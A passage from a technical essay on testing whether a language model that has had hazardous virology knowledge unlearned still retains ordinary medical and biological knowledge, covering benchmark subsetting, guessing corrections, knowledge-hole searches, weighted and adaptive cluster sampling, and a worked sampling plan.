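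| MINCE | Average score on a full benchmark | Answers from 7 models, used only to set the size | 1,500 questions for MMLU |
| Submodular selection | Scores on the benchmarks left out | Earlier models' scores, from 5,452 models for MMLU | A few whole benchmarks or subjects |

All four predict averages or total scores, so none was built to find local damage. An average error of 2 points, which Polo and colleagues achieved on MMLU, is good enough to place a model on a leaderboard but as large as some of the losses a hospital would want to detect. One hundred questions are also too few to cover each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. A random sample of that size would leave out medical genetics about half the time.

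tinyBenchmarks groups questions with similar item response parameters, takes one from each group and weights it by the group's size. It then estimates the new model's abilities and uses them to predict its answers to the remaining questions. When Polo and colleagues tried this on 40 models specialized for fields such as biology, code and finance, the error rose only slightly. This is fairly encouraging, but those models were trained to add strengths, and the test measured only their overall averages. The researchers expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. A model that has lost the basics of virology but can still do advanced chemistry fits that description.

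Other results support this. *Anchor Points* reports that correlations learned from earlier models did not hold for all new ones, and predictions were worse for the outliers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, nearly all the methods beat the plain average of a random sample. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods lost this advantage. Across the experiments, predictions were less accurate for models whose answers differed more from those of the earlier models, while the accuracy of the plain average didn't depend on similarity.

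An altered model may give the same answers as the original on 95 percent of questions and so look very similar to familiar models. The tester wants to know about the few answers that differ, and predictions from other models are least reliable there.

Prediction works well for ordinary models because their scores on different subjects are closely related. Smola found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores on MMLU's 57 subjects across 5,452 models. A model that is good at college chemistry is usually good at high-school chemistry too, so running one of the two tests is enough. Removing a capability can break this link. If a developer removes knowledge of viruses, a good score in anatomy no longer predicts a good score in virology, even if it did in thousands of ordinary models.

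Smola also compares rules for choosing benchmarks, using an invented example in which one benchmark correlates with no other. The rules that predicted best in the experiments skip this outlier, because running it gives no information about the rest. A rule based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, picks it early because its score can't be predicted from the others. The entropy rule seems better suited to a preservation test, since damage to the ability the outlier measures would not show up on any other benchmark.

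Scales++ doesn't rely on earlier models' failures. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, and a program picks questions that represent different combinations of ratings. On a group of six benchmarks, the average error with 71 questions was 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. With 2 percent of the questions, about 570, both methods had an error of 1.4 points. Scales++ should work better on an altered model than the other methods that select particular questions, because damaging a model doesn't change the ratings. But the categories are broad, and a question about a virus could easily get the same ratings as one about a volcano. If the program kept only the volcano question to represent both, the check would miss the removal's effect on knowledge of viruses.

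### Random subsets

Das and colleagues found that, at the subset sizes they chose, the way they picked questions hardly affected the error. To choose a size, MINCE draws 10,000 random subsets of each size and records how far the subset score is from the full score for the worst-predicted of the seven models. It stops increasing the size when another step lowers the 95th percentile of this error by less than a point. At the chosen sizes, plain random samples, samples stratified by category and samples drawn from clusters of similar questions all had an average error of 0.85 points on MMLU, and their errors differed by less than 0.2 points on two other benchmarks.

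Strata can still be useful in a preservation set, because Das and colleagues measured only the overall score. A proportional sample of 1,500 MMLU questions would include only about 11 on medical genetics, too few to measure a 10-point loss in that subject.

The study also tested models compressed to run on small devices, which are its closest equivalent to a damaged model. Phi-4-mini shows how much the result can depend on the benchmark. The table compares its scores before and after compression on the full benchmarks and on the MINCE subsets, with losses calculated from the reported scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as length limits.

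| Test | Before | After | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all questions | 67.9 | 59.0 | 9.0 |
| MMLU, subset | 68.3 | 59.7 | 8.6 |
| IFEval, all prompts | 75.7 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| IFEval, subset | 77.5 | 54.2 | 23.3 |

The MMLU subset estimated the drop in MMLU score almost correctly, but the IFEval subset overstated the drop in IFEval score by 10 points. Both subsets had predicted the original model's score to within 2 points. A subset that accurately predicts an undamaged model's score may therefore still mismeasure damage, though this evidence comes from one model and one draw of 250 prompts.

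Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why random subsets usually work but occasionally fail badly. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average this out. Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few inexpensive models score closest to their averages over a larger pool. Over 44 text benchmarks and six sample sizes, its average error was 2.92 points, compared with 3.47 for random subsets and 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks.

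The shared shift matters less in a preservation test because both versions of the model answer the same questions, which removes most of it. A tester could still use the idea by choosing, within each stratum, a random subset on which the original model scores about as well as on the whole pool. This would prevent an unusually easy or hard set, but the set could still miss the damaged topics.

A preservation test can also use the original model's own answers as predictions, which are better than predictions from a collection of other models. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested predicts every answer from earlier models, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on a random sample. When the new models were unfamiliar, it beat the plain average more reliably than the other methods tested. Before-and-after testing works similarly, starting from the original model's answers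 and correcting for the altered model's losses on a random sample.

### Keeping only what the original model got right

Many researchers, including Cohen et al. and Chang and Lee, drop the questions that the original model answered incorrectly, because these can't show a loss. *ForgetBench* (2026), which follows facts through a series of edits, counts only answers that are correct in one round and checks whether they are still correct in the next.

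Keeping only the questions the original model answered correctly is useful for measuring how many of them the modified model gets wrong, but it also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose the original model knows the answers to 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. On average, it will guess 12.5 of those correctly, so the filter will keep 62.5 questions, 20 percent of which are lucky guesses.

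Suppose a removal destroys no knowledge but changes the weights enough to produce new guesses. Three quarters of the 12.5 lucky answers, or 9.4, will become wrong. The test will show a loss of 15 percent of the questions kept, even though no knowledge was lost. About 9.4 of the answers that were wrong before the removal will also become right, but the test won't count them because the filter removed those questions.

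Keeping all 100 questions brings the gains back. In this example they balance the losses, and the average loss is zero. The tester can also convert accuracy into an estimate of how much the model knows. If A is its accuracy and k the number of options, the share of answers it knows is

K = (kA − 1) / (k − 1)

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 62.5 to 55 percent, the share the model can answer without guessing falls from 50 to 40 percent, a loss of one fifth. If we kept only the questions the model answered correctly before the removal, the same fall would look like a loss of 27 percent. These estimates assume that a guessing model picks each option equally often, but real models can often rule out an option or prefer a certain letter.

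Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count lost answers separately from gained ones and subtract the number they expect from guessing. With A′ as the accuracy afterward, their correction is

(1 − A) / (k − 1) × (1 − A′)

This correction goes in the right direction but is too small. For the model that only reshuffles its guesses, it is 0.125 × 0.375, or 4.7 points, half of the 9.4 points lost to guessing. The formula uses the model's error rate over all questions, 37.5 percent, but the lucky answers are all to questions the model doesn't know, where a new guess is wrong 75 percent of the time. If the model still doesn't know those answers after the removal, the expected loss from guessing is (1 − A) / k, which gives the full 9.4 points.

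Another remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in a different order, and keep it only if the model is right every time. With four options, three independent guesses have a 1 in 64 chance of all being right, so fewer than one of the 50 guessed questions would be expected to survive, and lucky answers would make up about 1.5 percent of the set. However, the filter also drops facts that the model knows but doesn't always produce. If a removal tends to damage weakly held knowledge, a stricter filter will hide more of that damage.

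*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) applies a strict filter of this kind to problems that a model solves during training. It counts a problem as mastered only if all of the model's repeated attempts are correct, and its strict measure uses 16 attempts. Of 1,275 later checks on mastered problems, 269, or about 21 percent, had both correct and incorrect attempts. Counting attempts shows partial losses that a single answer would miss, such as a fall from 16 correct attempts to 12. But some of these apparent losses could come from the filter. A model with a steady 95 percent chance of solving a problem gets all 16 attempts right 44 percent of the time, so the problem can easily count as mastered and then have an incorrect attempt at the next check even though the model hasn't changed.

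The tester can avoid this by using one set of the original model's answers to choose the questions and a second set to measure its score. In the guessing example, the tester keeps 62.5 questions after the first round. When the original model answers those again with the options reordered, it gets the 50 it knows and guesses about 3 more correctly, for a score of 85 percent. An altered model that knows the same facts also gets 85 percent, so the measured loss is zero. This seems the best remedy for most preservation tests because it needs no formula for guessing and only one more round of questions to the original model.

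Asking for written answers makes lucky guesses rarer and can expose damage that multiple choice hides. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* suggests that methods that push a model away from its original answers risk causing such hidden damage. Written answers are harder to score, though. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialized for code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer difficult to extract.

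### Comparing outputs without an answer key

Editing benchmarks often skip the filter and compare the edited model's answers with a key. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how well such keys match what a model knew before any edit. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE and had another language model judge the answers. About 33 percent agreed with the key, compared with 51 percent on a version of CounterFact. On the other two thirds of the zsRE questions, the model disagreed with the key before any edit, so a wrong answer afterward is not evidence that the edit caused damage.

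The usual scoring rules made this worse. Even when the model knew the zsRE answer, its response exactly matched the reference answer only 0.5 percent of the time, often because it gave the answer in a sentence or in another form. Under a more lenient rule, the model sees the correct answer piece by piece and is scored on how often it predicts the next piece. The scores were 40.6 percent for facts the model knew and 37.6 percent for facts it didn't, so this rule hardly measures knowledge. Once a model has seen "Massachusetts", it can continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

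Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the key and comparing the model with its former self. For each question, they take the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible first piece of its answer, before the edit (p) and after it (q). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them is

Σ p · log(p / q)

and is zero if nothing has changed. Their other measure, *top-k overlap*, is easier to interpret. It takes the k most likely pieces before and after the edit and reports the percentage that appear in both lists.

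These measures detect changes that scores based on answer keys miss. The researchers edited Llama with the method MEMIT, varying the strength of its penalty on side effects by a factor of 10,000. As the penalty weakened, the overlap of the top five pieces on the CounterFact questions fell from 94.1 to 71.8 percent. A standard score, which measures whether the model prefers the old answer to the edited one, fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent. The new measures also ranked ten editing methods similarly on both datasets, whereas the older scores gave almost unrelated rankings on the two.

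The evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. The penalty is designed to limit changes inside the model, so a measure of how much the output changed should track the penalty closely whether or not the changes matter. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France starts its answer with "Paris" 60 percent of the time and "The" 30 percent of the time, and an edit swaps these probabilities. The model now usually writes "The capital is Paris", which is just as good. If the two starting words had been "Paris" and "Rome", the same swap would have made the usual answer wrong. In both cases, the divergence is 0.21 and the top-1 overlap is zero.

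The measures can also miss real damage because they cover only the start of the answer. A model might still begin "The shuttle first flew in" and then give the wrong year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture longer answers or alternative valid ones.

Distance between outputs is better for choosing which answers to read than for measuring damage. It can detect changes even on questions the original model got wrong, where an answer key doesn't help. To learn what a given distance means, the tester can have people judge a sample of answers at small, medium and large distances and count how many have become worse. Like activation distances, these measures need access that the provider of a rented model may not allow.

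### Questions that lose more than a general decline predicts

Psychometricians have a method for finding questions with *differential item functioning*, where people with the same overall ability have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for pupils who have, even if both groups are equally good at mathematics.

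For a preservation test, the two groups are the original and the altered model, and the tester looks for questions on which the altered model does worse than its general decline would predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a removal lowers a model's ability from 1 to 0.5, and that 20 questions on infection control all have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. The item response curve gives the model an 82 percent chance of answering each question correctly before the removal and a 68 percent chance after it. The altered model should therefore get between 13 and 14 of the 20 right, with a standard deviation of about 2. If it gets only 4 right, the general decline can't explain the result, and the removal has probably damaged the model's knowledge of infection control in particular.

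The tester needs a group of questions because a single right-or-wrong answer from one model gives very little information. The tester also needs to know the questions' difficulty and discrimination, which are usually estimated from the answers of many other models. These data are more useful for defining ordinary decline, so that the tester can search for departures from it, than for choosing the questions.

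The estimate of the model's general decline must exclude damage specific to particular topics. If half the questions come from damaged topics, the altered model's estimated ability will fall sharply, and the losses in those topics will look ordinary. When testing people, testers often remove the suspicious questions, estimate ability again and repeat the comparison. With an altered model, the tester can estimate ability from subjects far from the removed capability, provided the removal has not damaged those too.

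School testers look for questions that stand out because they may be unfair, and may remove them. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the text of 42,180 questions in school tests of English and mathematics. Many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test blueprint included on purpose, so removing those questions would have narrowed the test without making it fairer. The case for keeping questions that stand out is stronger in a preservation set, because a question whose score falls far more than the others may be the only sign that the model has lost a topic.

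## Searching for damage and sampling it

When a model's score on a question falls unexpectedly, testing similar questions can reveal more damage, but failures found this way don't show how common the damage is. Epidemic testing has the same problem. *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation* (2020) explains that tracing the contacts of infected people can find more cases than an initial random sample alone. However, the share of those contacts who test positive would overstate the infection rate in the whole population. A developer therefore needs to choose questions differently when looking for failures to fix than when estimating how often users will run into them.

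### Searching for knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for side effects that standard exams miss. It defines a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the altered model answers badly, and whose answer isn't in the forget set. The last condition excludes intended forgetting.

They first looked for damage close to the target. For three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO, the forget set held 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons. A language model picked four key terms from each text and wrote a harmless question about each term, such as what a sugar-coated pill is for. Another model removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set, which left 161 of the 200 questions. For RMU, which was used to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, the same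 procedure left 105 of 1,000.

To search more widely, they trained a question generator by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that get a higher reward. The generator, itself a language model, wrote a question, the altered model answered it, and a judge model scored the pair. Invalid questions scored 0, valid questions with gibberish answers scored 10, and other valid questions scored in between, with higher scores for worse answers. The generator also got extra reward for variety, to keep it from repeating one successful question. The researchers collected every question that scored 10 during training, then removed invalid questions, questions that overlapped with the forget set, and near-duplicates. This left 75 of 1,627 questions for RMU and 300 to 350 for the other methods.

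Some of the failures were far from the target. A model altered by gradient ascent repeated the word "here" over and over when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The RMU failures were closer to biology, and included one on a question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model gave the lowest score, 1 out of 10, along with accuracy on MMLU. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a retain term and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget-set prompts.

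| Method | Questions near the target | Questions from the generator | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| NPO + retain | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 | 57.4 |

The original models almost never got the lowest score on either set of questions, so the altered models had damage that barely showed in their MMLU scores.

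### What the percentages measure

The researchers kept these 75 questions because the RMU model had already answered them with gibberish. The model failed again on 74 of them, or 98.7 percent. This shows that the failures were repeatable, but not how many of a user's questions would fail.

In another of their experiments, the search found terrible answers whether the measured damage near the target was slight or severe. They saved the LLMU model at several stages of training and ran a new search on each. At step 600, 0.6 percent of the answers to questions near the target (1 in 161) got the lowest score. By step 740, 38.5 percent did. Over the same steps, the average score on the generator's questions only fell from 1.27 to 1.13 out of 10.

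The 75.2 percent is more informative. The 161 questions were written before anyone had seen the altered model's answers, so this is a real failure rate for that set. But the set covers only subjects close to the target, and the figure comes from the worst of the four methods. The rate also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers reran LLMU with three random seeds, adjusting all the weights instead of a small added set, the share of answers near the target that got the lowest score fell from 38.5 percent to about 24 percent.

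The search's reward also didn't depend on the original model's answers, so it didn't enforce the condition that the original answers well. On the generator's questions for the three methods other than RMU, the original model averaged about 6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 on the questions near the target. Some of these questions, such as what makes the model feel most alive, may never have had a good answer. A tester can fix this by dropping questions that the original model answers poorly. Running the same search against the original model would also help, because it would show how many failures the generator can find when nothing has been removed.

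### Repairing holes and finding more

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it further on the questions they had found. An ordinary training term cut the share of lowest scores on the generator's questions to 10.6 percent, and a KL penalty cut it to zero. But the model also relearned some of what it was supposed to forget. The share of harmful answers to the forget-set requests rose from zero to 10 percent with the ordinary term and to 90 percent with the KL penalty. A new search found further failures in both repaired models.

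They then added 600 of the generator's questions and 100 of those near the target to the retain set and repeated the removal and the search, for three rounds. After the first round, the share of very low scores on the 600 questions fell only from 89.7 to 62.0 percent, even though the model had trained on them. Each new search produced a set of questions on which 87 to 95 percent of answers got the lowest score.

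They conclude that fixing some holes opens others. This may be true, but the new searches are weak evidence for it. The generator looked for failures in each new model until it found them, so we can't tell from a rate near 90 percent every time whether the model had more or fewer holes than before. The earlier search may also have missed failures that were already there. The questions near the target are a better comparison because they stayed the same. Their share of lowest scores went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, although the same 100 questions were in the retain set every round. Swings that large could easily come from differences between training runs. In the three-seed experiment, scores near the target had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the 10-point scale.

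*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that take both images and text. It uses 800 prompts on harmless subjects such as baking, not a search for failures. The prompts reuse the structure of harmful answers in the forget set, such as a list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B". In one, a person trying to open a stubborn jar lists two methods they have already considered and asks for others.

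The average score estimates how an altered model handles prompts of this kind, because nobody chose these prompts for their bad answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU cut the average from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, while scores on two of three standard image benchmarks stayed about the same or rose. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a method that combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty left the average almost unchanged, at 7.13 compared with 7.19. But the altered model complied with more harmful requests than the original did, so there had been no successful removal to cause side effects. The researchers' proposed repair method kept answer quality at 7.07 on LLaVA with no harmful compliance, but on Qwen it raised compliance with harmful requests from 17 to 80 percent.

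### Predicting damage before a removal

Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked in *PREUNLEARN* whether a developer could predict, before removing anything, where damage would occur. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten domains by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain. They removed each of the 100 forget sets separately and tested the resulting models at three distances: on the forget set itself, other passages from the same domain, and passages from the other nine domains.

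The main measure was *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity was on average 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other text from the same domain and 2.4 times on text from other domains. The order was the same for both models and all three methods tested, though NPO and a method called UNDIAL changed perplexity far less.

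Worse predictions don't always mean wrong answers, so they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages for the Llama models altered by gradient ascent.

| Passages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The accuracy losses come from one model and one method. Most of the fall in losses is between the forget set and everything else, and the gap between 3.6 and 2.9 points is small. The 2.9-point loss on distant subjects still matters because most subjects are distant. If 5 percent of a hospital's questions were in the target's domain (an invented figure), about 94 percent of the lost answers would be outside it. A search that stayed close to the target would miss nearly all of them.

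To predict the damage, Su and colleagues defined a ratio for each pair of forget set and test set:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the test set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

Each perplexity ratio is the perplexity after the removal divided by the perplexity before it. ρ is 0 if the removal did no damage on the test set, and 1 if it did as much damage there as on the target. With the Llama averages for gradient ascent, ρ would be about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for other domains.

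They trained three kinds of statistical predictor to estimate ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, their variety and how far apart the two sets were in meaning. The predictors had no access to the altered model. The researchers tested them on each of nine domains in turn, after training on the other eight, and on a tenth domain that was never used in training. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ρ that a predictor accounts for. The middle column is for whichever predictor did best on the nine domains, since a developer couldn't know in advance which would do best on a new one.

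| Model and method | Best predictor, leaving out one domain at a time | Same predictor on the unseen domain | Best of three on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

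The predictors account for half or more of the variation in a new domain, which is a good result for features that come only from the texts, although a single unseen domain is a small test. It is less clear how well they rank topics by risk. For gradient ascent, the paper reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.93 in one place and 0.54 for Llama in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

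The predictors also had to be trained on the results of 90 earlier removals with the same model and method. This would suit a company that removes something every week, but not one doing its first removal. A developer without that history could still use the strongest single feature, the distance in meaning between the forget set and the test passages. On Llama, this distance had a rank correlation with damage of 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the method, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the full set of features.

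### Sampling risky topics more heavily

A rough prediction is enough if it only decides how often the tester asks about each topic. The tester draws risky topics with a higher probability, then corrects for this by dividing each result by that topic's chance of selection. This correction is *inverse-probability weighting*. The Survey Statistician (2023) describes the 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson that introduced the estimator as a seminal work of sampling theory. The estimated share of damaged topics is

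(1/N) · Σ y / π

where N is the number of topics in the whole domain, y is 1 for a damaged topic and 0 for an undamaged one, π is the topic's chance of selection, and the sum runs over the topics tested.

Suppose a hospital has a list of 10,000 topics, and a predictor marks 500 of them as risky. The tester draws 250 topics at random from the risky group and 250 from the rest, and finds damage in 50 of the sampled risky topics and 5 of the others.

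| Group | Topics | Tested | Chance of selection | Damaged topics found | Weight of each | Estimated damaged topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Others | 9,500 | 250 | 0.026 | 5 | 38 | 190 |

The raw rate is 55 out of 500, or 11 percent. The weighted estimate is 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9 percent. About two thirds of the estimated damage is in topics that the predictor did not mark as risky, so repairing only the risky group would miss most of it.

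Drawing half the sample from the risky group makes the estimate of the overall rate slightly less precise, with a 95 percent margin of about 1.6 points either way, compared with 1.4 for 500 topics drawn at random from the whole list. But the random draw would find only about 15 damaged topics instead of 55, leaving the developer much less to learn from. Neyman allocation, which divides the sample to measure the overall rate as precisely as possible, would take only about 65 of the 500 topics from the risky group.

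The weighted estimate also depends heavily on a few results. Each of the five damaged topics outside the risky group stands for 38 topics, so finding one more would raise the estimate from 2.9 to about 3.3 percent. A scoring mistake outside the risky group changes the estimate 19 times as much as one inside it, so those five topics are worth checking by hand.

A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every topic has a known chance of selection above zero. If the tester leaves out topics that look safe, weighting can't account for them. The correction also doesn't work on failures collected by a search like the one by Ko and colleagues. The generator changed throughout its training and the researchers kept only its successes, so there is no usable chance of selection to divide by.

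A search can still help decide where to sample. If a generator produces a question about edible mushrooms that the model gets wrong, the tester can mark food safety as risky and draw new questions at random from that part of the list. The estimate uses only the randomly drawn questions, because including the generator's failures would inflate the estimated failure rate by an unknown amount.

### When damage comes in patches

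Theory gives some reason to expect damaged topics to lie close together. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, in a simple linear model, gradient ascent does the most unnecessary damage to examples whose internal representations are close to that of the forgotten example. Language models are far more complicated, but the damage from JensUn fits this pattern, since the model could no longer answer any of the space shuttle questions it had previously answered correctly.

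Biologists who survey rare birds have a similar problem, because most sites have none but a site with one bird often has more nearby. Steven Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, worked out how to follow up such finds without biasing the population estimate. To apply the method to a preservation test, the tester lists topics, decides which ones are neighbors, and then tests a random sample. Whenever a topic is damaged, the tester also tests all its neighbors, and continues until no untested topic borders a damaged one.

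A connected group of damaged topics is a *network*. The undamaged topics around it are *edge units*. The plain average over everything tested is biased, because one damaged topic in the first sample brings in its whole network. Thompson's correction weights each network by the inverse of the chance that the first sample would hit it. For a network of m topics and a first sample of n out of N, that chance is

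α = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An edge unit counts only if it was in the first sample.

Suppose a removal has damaged a patch of 40 connected topics on viral disease, and the tester starts with a random sample of 250 of 10,000 topics (invented numbers again). The sample hits the patch with probability 0.64, so the patch counts as 40 / 0.64, or about 63 topics. A damaged topic with no damaged neighbors is sampled with probability 0.025, so it counts as 1 / 0.025, or 40 topics. If the tester finds the patch and one isolated topic, the estimate is 103 damaged topics, or 1.0 percent. If following up the patch also meant testing 30 undamaged edge units, the plain average would be 41 damaged topics out of 319 tested, or 13 percent.

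This method is less useful for estimating the overall rate of damage. Thompson tried it on a map of 400 squares. When he recorded only whether each square contained anything, which is like recording whether a topic is damaged, the method did worse than an ordinary random sample of the same expected size unless the first sample included at least about 50 squares. With a first sample of 10, its variance was 1.7 times as high as the random sample's. Finding the other 39 topics in a patch shows the developer how far the damage extends, but adds little information about the rate beyond what the first sample provided.

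The method did much better when he counted the objects in each square and they were tightly clustered. Its variance was then 2.8 to 13.9 times lower than a random sample's. If the damage is much worse in some parts of a patch than in others, a tester could take advantage of this by asking several questions on each topic and recording the share of answers lost.

Adaptive cluster sampling also makes the amount of sampling hard to plan, because nobody knows in advance how large the patches are. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, recommend setting a high threshold for following up a find and defining neighbors narrowly. In a preservation test, the threshold might be two lost answers on a topic instead of one, so that a single random error doesn't start a long search.

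They also describe a simpler design that may suit a preservation test better. In a survey of rare buttercups, researchers divided the land into 12 strata of 25 plots and checked three random plots in each. They found buttercups in three strata and surveyed those completely, checking 102 of the 300 plots in total. A tester could similarly check three topics in each subject, then test every topic in any subject where one of the three is damaged. The tester would know beforehand the most topics each subject could require, and wouldn't have to decide which topics are neighbors.

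The weights work the same way. If a subject has 25 topics and 10 are damaged, three random topics will include at least one damaged topic 80 percent of the time, so the subject counts as 10 / 0.80, or 12.5 damaged topics. If only one is damaged, the chance is 12 percent and the subject counts as 1 / 0.12, or 8.3 damaged topics.

Any of these designs can miss a patch entirely. In the example with 40 damaged topics on viral disease, the first sample would contain none of them 36 percent of the time, so the tester would never follow them up. The estimate is correct on average over many possible samples, but a developer who draws only one could release the model without knowing about the patch. If even one such patch would be dangerous, the developer should also search for it directly, using predicted risk, expert suspicion or a question generator. Finding nothing would not rule the patch out,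 because the search may not have covered the right topics.

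## A sampling plan worked through

Suppose a developer has removed the hazardous part of virology from a model and wants to offer it to hospitals and medical schools, which need it to still know ordinary medicine and biology. The plan proposed here uses 1,000 questions to check whether it does. The plan doesn't describe a real test, and all the figures for the model are invented. The questions cover only harmless knowledge, such as why flu vaccines change each year.

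### Stating the domain

The developer starts by writing down what the result will be about:

*Questions about medicine and biology that patients, students and health workers ask in English. Current reference works agree on the answer, and no answer would help anyone make or spread a pathogen. The model replies in its own words, in a short paragraph at most, without looking anything up.*

This leaves out other languages, images, programming and patients' records. The developer should document these omissions, as the National Research Council asked the armed services to do. A hospital that wants the model to explain laboratory results can then see that it needs other test questions too.

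### Collecting the topics

The sampling frame is a list of topics from three sources, because each source has different gaps.

An encyclopedia supplies topics at every distance from the target. In the Wikipedia ranking that *RippleBench* used, the articles closest to influenza B virus include other flu viruses. Rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, herd immunity between 250th and 500th, and lists of films after that. But encyclopedia articles mostly describe things and contain less practical guidance, such as when a nurse should change gloves.

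Nursing, medicine and biology syllabi cover such practical knowledge, but they leave out questions that no examiner would set, such as whether it is safe to share a towel with someone who has a cold sore.

For those, the developer needs questions from real users. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) selected 11,000 health conversations from two large public collections of chatbot logs. The messages were short, and 45 percent of the conversations had more than one user message. The researchers kept only English conversations and removed academic ones, so a student revising for a virology exam would not appear.

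Collections of health questions can also miss whole diseases. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks and found 39 that mentioned malaria and 25 that mentioned tuberculosis. A random draw of 250 questions from that pool would include neither disease about 42 percent of the time. Both are infections, so removing virology could plausibly affect the model's answers about them.

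The source of the prompts can determine whether a test finds any damage. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. The model's answers were somewhat worse on one collection of prompts, which asked it to complete text about particular people and things, but almost no different on two other collections.

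The developer merges the three lists, removes duplicates and checks each list against the others. If the encyclopedia list has only 340 of the 400 topics in the syllabi, it is missing 15 percent of what the courses teach.

### Filling the blueprint

The plan forms strata mainly by closeness in meaning to the hazardous material. It weights each stratum by the share of users' questions that the developer expects in it.

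| Stratum | Contents | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Viruses and viral disease | Why do flu vaccines change each year? | 0.05 |
| Near | Other infections and the immune system | How do doctors test for tuberculosis? | 0.15 |
| Far | Genetics, cell biology and drugs | What does insulin do? | 0.30 |
| Farthest | The rest of medicine and biology | How do you treat a sprained ankle? | 0.50 |

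*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of dual-use biology, uses a simpler version of this division. It treats MMLU's virology questions as adjacent to the hazardous subject, and general biology and non-science subjects as farther away. It also measures refusals separately from wrong answers, which is worth copying because a model that refuses to discuss measles needs a different repair from one that answers questions about measles incorrectly.

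A language model can do the first sorting of several thousand topics. When Rajkomar and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify health questions, a model from another company agreed with it on 90 percent of the labels they compared. Two physicians judged 97 percent of the labels in a sample of 80 questions to be reasonable. It is easier for a label to seem reasonable to physicians than to match the one they would have assigned themselves, so experts should sort the topics near a boundary.

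Each stratum gets 250 questions, which the blueprint divides by form and wording. The division is based on an assumption, made for illustration only, that a fifth of users' questions share a sentence form with the forget set and a fifth share its distinctive words.

| Questions in each stratum | Other words | Distinctive words from the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Other forms | 160 | 40 |
| Forms found in the forget set | 40 | 10 |

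"Strain" might be one of the distinctive words. A question in the nearest stratum could use it to mean a type of flu virus, and one in the farthest could use it to mean a pulled muscle. Ten questions are too few to report separately, but across the four strata, 200 questions share the forget set's forms and 200 share its words.

To test the effect of context, as Ling and colleagues did, the developer takes 60 random questions from each stratum and asks each one twice more, once after a harmless passage and once after a passage about biosecurity policy with no technical detail. The main average uses only questions asked alone.

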